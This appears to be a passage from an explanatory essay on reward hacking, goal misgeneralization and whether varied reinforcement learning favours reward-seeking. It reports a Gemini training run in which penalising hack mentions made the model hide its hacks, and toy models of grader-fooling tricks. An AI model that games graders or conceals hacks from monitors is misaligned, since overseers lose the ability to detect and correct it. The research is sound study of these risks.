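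Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a hack can reduce the mentions without reducing the hacks, although the same document reports that including a monitor for such mentions in the reward can improve a model when training pressure is low. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

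Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a small improvement even though hacking had increased.

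Mentioning a hack and committing one were highly correlated at the start of this run, like two redundant cues. The model could avoid the penalty on its reasoning by not hacking or by not writing about it, and judging by the figures, it seems to have mostly learned the second. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused them to decline in this run. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

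Even without the penalty, the written reasoning is incomplete, since the model already failed to mention about one hack in nine when the run began. OpenAI recommends studying how models reason about feedback and oversight throughout training, partly because this reasoning may not remain visible in what they write. Saved checkpoints make this possible. If an early version discusses its grader and a later one behaves the same way without mentioning it, the early reasoning may be the best available clue to what the later version has learned.

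## How much decoupled training data changes the learned rule?

The obvious remedy for correlated cues is to add training examples in which they disagree. Langosco and colleagues tested how much this helps by training several CoinRun agents and varying, from one agent to the next, how often the coin was in a random place instead of at the far right.

They counted how often agents died or got stuck in levels like the training ones, and how often agents missed a randomly placed coin and ran on to the end of the level. As a baseline, they calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see.

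Agents trained without any randomly placed coins did a little better than this baseline. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents pursued the coin far more reliably, and raising that percentage improved the results further. If these agents trained on 100,000 levels, as the original agent did, 2% would be 2,000 levels.

In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues returned to the maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. This time they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the team found somewhat surprising.

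### Why was 2% enough in one game but not the other?

The maze agents probably saw the cues conflict far more often than the CoinRun agents did. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of four squares, it lies outside the exact corner 75% of the time. The number of conflicts therefore can't explain the difference.

A more likely explanation is how far apart the cues were when they disagreed. A randomly placed coin can be anywhere the agent can reach, so in those levels the end of the level doesn't predict where the coin is. In the maze, the larger region meant that the cheese was no longer always on one square, but it was still always near the corner. An agent could head for the upper right, look for the cheese once it got there, and lose almost nothing.

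The CoinRun agent may also need to change its behavior less than the maze agent. It starts at the left, so running right usually brings it closer to the coin wherever the coin is, and it only has to learn to stop for the coin. When the cheese is in the lower left of a maze, the agent can need a different route from the start. Langosco and colleagues did not test either explanation.

In the linear example, any share of conflict cases above zero eventually leads to the intended rule, but a smaller share makes training take longer if nothing else changes. Suppose two equally large cues disagree in a share *q* of the examples, and the intended cue is always right. Gradient descent then learns the cues' combined weight (1 − *q*)/*q* times faster than it learns how to divide that weight between them, which is 49 times faster at 2% and 9 times faster at 10%.

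The first few conflict cases added to the training data can also help more than later ones. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model of a network learning XOR, the intended rule initially grows at a rate of about 0.15 with 2% conflict cases and 0.40 with 10%, so a fifth as many conflict cases give more than a third of the growth rate. However, later training on correlated data can overwrite this benefit, as it did in Park and colleagues' texture experiments.

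### Finding the rare levels automatically

Designers can move the coin only if they suspect that its position matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find useful conflict cases without knowing the proxy goal. An *adversary*, a second part of the training system, keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve.

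A *level* is one arrangement of the environment, such as a particular maze containing a mouse and a piece of cheese. Suppose the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. A level can be distinguishing even if some agents heading for the corner would pick up the cheese, for example when two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on only one.

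The adversary doesn't use these categories. It uses *regret*, the difference between the best expected reward possible in a level and the reward the agent's policy can expect there:

regret(policy, level) = best possible reward in the level − reward of the policy in the level

Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises average reward. *Minimax regret* training instead minimises the largest regret that any choice of levels can produce. For example, suppose the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels but only 10% of deployment levels. The clumsy policy in the table fails at random in 1.5% of levels, wherever the cheese is.

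| Policy | Reward, cheese in corner | Reward, cheese elsewhere | Average in training | Largest regret | Average in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Go to the cheese, clumsily | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.985 |
| Go to the cheese, perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The policy that ignores the cheese has a higher average reward than the clumsy one that seeks it, but it does worse on regret. Its regret is 0 in the corner levels and 1 in the others, so the adversary raises the share of the others from 1% to 100%. The mouse now earns no reward until it learns to go to the cheese. Suppose it reaches 99% success in these levels but drops to 95% in the corner ones. The largest regret is then 0.05, in the corner levels, so the adversary switches back to them.

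Choosing levels by regret works better here than choosing the levels with the lowest reward. If walls completely surround the cheese, every policy earns 0. An adversary looking for low reward might keep choosing that maze, even though the mouse can learn nothing from it. The maze has zero regret because no policy could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training that stops within a small distance, ε, of the best possible score. They prove that if distinguishing levels make up no more than ε of the training levels, ordinary training can end with a policy that fully pursues the proxy goal in deployment. When ε is 0.02, the policy that always goes to the corner is an example. The proof shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

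The second result guarantees that a policy within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret earns within ε of the best possible reward, whatever mix of levels it meets later. When the agent can see the whole level, the lowest possible maximum regret is zero, because a policy could in principle act optimally in every level. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore cannot lose more than ε reward in any level by pursuing the wrong goal.

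In experiments with computer-generated grid worlds, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralization when levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one were rare. Methods based on regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns, were more robust. Some agents still learned the wrong goal, but fewer did under the more advanced methods. Practical methods have to estimate regret, since nobody knows the best possible reward in every complicated level, and the adversary that chooses training levels can miss the ones that matter. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the largest regret.

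The method needs access to distinguishing levels before deployment, for example in a simulator that can generate them, and a reward that is correct in those levels. If the program that gives the reward checks only whether the mouse is in the corner, then in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that goes to the cheese has a regret of 1 and one that goes to the corner has none. The adversary would still find the distinguishing levels, but training on them would teach the mouse to go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases like these.

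### A proxy that follows the reward everywhere

Moving the coin or the cheese during training separates the proxy from the intended goal because the proxy is tied to a particular scene. A language model trained with an automated grader could learn to seek the grader's approval, a proxy that isn't tied to any one scene or task. The grader approves of whatever each task rewards, such as short code or polite letters, so changing the task doesn't separate approval from the intended goal.

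A policy that maximizes approval also maximizes reward in every level. It therefore has zero regret, and the adversary can't find a level where it has any. The minimax regret guarantee still holds, but it covers the grader's reward, which may differ from what the developers want.

A better grader doesn't separate the two aims either. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on its tests but solves the task properly because it expects a grader to catch the cheating.

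Changing the scenes may therefore remove many local proxies but not approval. Several researchers have tried to work out whether varied training also actively favours reward-seeking.

### The behavioural selection model

Much of this work starts from the *behavioural selection model*. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever inside a model led to rewarded behaviour, so a pattern of reasoning should gain influence if it leads to actions that get more reward than the alternatives. To predict which pattern will end up in control, researchers have to consider both this selection and each pattern's initial strength. A "pattern" here can be anything from a habit of closing brackets to a long-term aim.

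A model trained on varied tasks could earn full reward by doing what its developers want, by seeking the grader's approval, or by learning a separate habit for each kind of task. Variety should make the separate habits less likely, because a model that relies on them has none for a new kind of task, whereas a model with either general aim may already know what to do.

Biologists describe selection with the Price equation. In the equation's simplest form, a trait's average level in a population changes in proportion to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for reinforcement learning, with a model's possible answers in place of organisms and reward in place of reproductive success.

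For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these earn 0.1 more reward on average than the rest. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. If only 0.1% of answers involve such reasoning, the covariance is about 0.0001, which is 160 times smaller. A trait that never appears has a covariance of zero, so selection can't strengthen it.

Training can strengthen a trait that is correlated with higher reward but doesn't cause it. If a model's better answers also happen to be more cheerful, training can make the model more cheerful even though the grader ignores tone. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*, and found that estimates from the equation closely matched how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning. A hitchhiking trait is much like the grass in photos of cows, which is correlated with the label "cow" but doesn't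 determine it.

### Toy scaling laws for reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay from early 2026, studies the question about variety with a small mathematical model. It divides attempts at a task into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model being trained reasons about how to get reward and acts on its conclusion. In the other kind, it uses a local skill that earns reward, without reasoning about reward. Each kind has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and training makes the more successful kind more common.

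Reward-seeking and the local skill can both eventually reach perfect performance. Once the local skill has done so, reward-seeking no longer has an advantage, so training stops favouring it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful and the local skill improves slowly. Reward-seeking can also win without starting out more successful if it improves quickly enough.

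The number of training environments affects whether a model comes to rely on reward-seeking or local skills, because learning transfers between environments. Reasoning about the grader in one environment makes the model somewhat more likely to do so in another, and practice in one can improve performance elsewhere. Adding environments favours reward-seeking if it starts with an advantage and transfers at least as well as local skills do. In the essay's simulations, more environments could offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold fall in the starting probability multiplied the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

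The pattern also appeared when the environments varied in difficulty and in similarity to one another. But the essay warns against taking the details seriously. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, adds up transfer from different environments linearly, and assumes that practising a local skill doesn't help a reward-seeking attempt at the same task. The last assumption is especially doubtful, because a reward-seeking model still has to know how to program to get a high score for its code.

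Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The team checked the framework on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

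Fixing the amount of computing power matters because adding environments then leaves less practice for each one. With 10,000 training attempts in one environment, a model can practice a skill that works only there up to 10,000 times. If the same attempts are split evenly across 100 environments, it can practice each local skill at most 100 times, but it can still use all 10,000 to practice a strategy that works everywhere.

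### What else would variety favour?

The same argument applies to any general strategy. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between environments, and it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Trying to do what the user asks is general too. Varied training may favor both this aim and reward-seeking over narrow habits without affecting which of the two the model learns.

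If the grader makes predictable mistakes, reward-seeking can earn slightly more reward than doing what the user asks, as with Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator. We therefore have more reason to expect reward-seeking from varied training when many of the environments have flawed graders. With good graders, the result may depend mainly on what the model was like before reinforcement learning.

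### Why the starting point matters

The research group Geodesic studied this with a toy model in which a few motives or actions compete. Each has a score, θ, and a higher score makes it more likely. Training changes the score of motive *i* in proportion to

π*ᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)

Here π*ᵢ* is the probability of the motive, *rᵢ* is the reward it earns and *r̄* is the average reward. The first factor makes common motives grow faster, because training can reinforce only what the model does.

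The starting probability has a large effect on how quickly a rare motive grows. Suppose a motive has one competitor and a constant advantage in reward. Under Geodesic's rule, it takes about nine times as long to reach a probability of one half from 0.1% as from 1%. In *Physics of RL*, the advantage changes as the local skill improves, so a motive that grows slowly at first can lose to its competitor.

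When two motives earn exactly the same reward, training increases the share of successes that come from the motive that was more common at the start. Suppose a model initially fails 90% of the time, succeeds out of a wish to help 6% of the time, and succeeds out of a wish for approval 4% of the time. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The wish to help accounts for 60% of successes at first, about 81% once the model succeeds in 90% of its attempts, and about 92% once it succeeds in 99%. If the two motives were swapped at the start, the rewards would be the same throughout training, but the wish for approval would become dominant instead.

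Geodesic also considered an example with unequal rewards, in which honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and a trick that fools the grader always works. A model that rarely tries the trick at first learns to work honestly, but switches to the trick with enough training. The model's initial tendencies can determine which of two equally rewarded motives it learns, but they only delay a motive that earns more. Chance also matters, because a few early successes with the trick can set off the same feedback.

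The toy model covers a single task, so it can't show how variety would interact with these effects. Geodesic also stresses that the toy model doesn't prove the effects occur in large language models. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) in which language models with a deliberately mixed starting point behaved similarly, but those models were also artificial.

Developers can influence a model's starting point, for instance through the documents it reads before fine-tuning. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that training can only reward motives the model tries out. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that motives such as reward-seeking will arise, and mentions *inoculation prompting* as one way to make them less likely. Developers write a training prompt that explicitly permits or requests a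 trick the grader would reward. A well-meaning model can then use the trick while following instructions, so it misses out on less reward. Redwood Research also doubts that reward-seeking has any special advantage over other motives that would score equally well.

The evidence from real training runs is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that the grader's influence grew during one run of o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Neither result tests the prediction about variety, because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many other ways. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test with small language models. Researchers would first fine-tune the models to make reward-seeking more likely, then apply reinforcement learning with different numbers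 of environments. If the prediction is right, models trained on more environments should need less of the initial fine-tuning to become reward-seeking.
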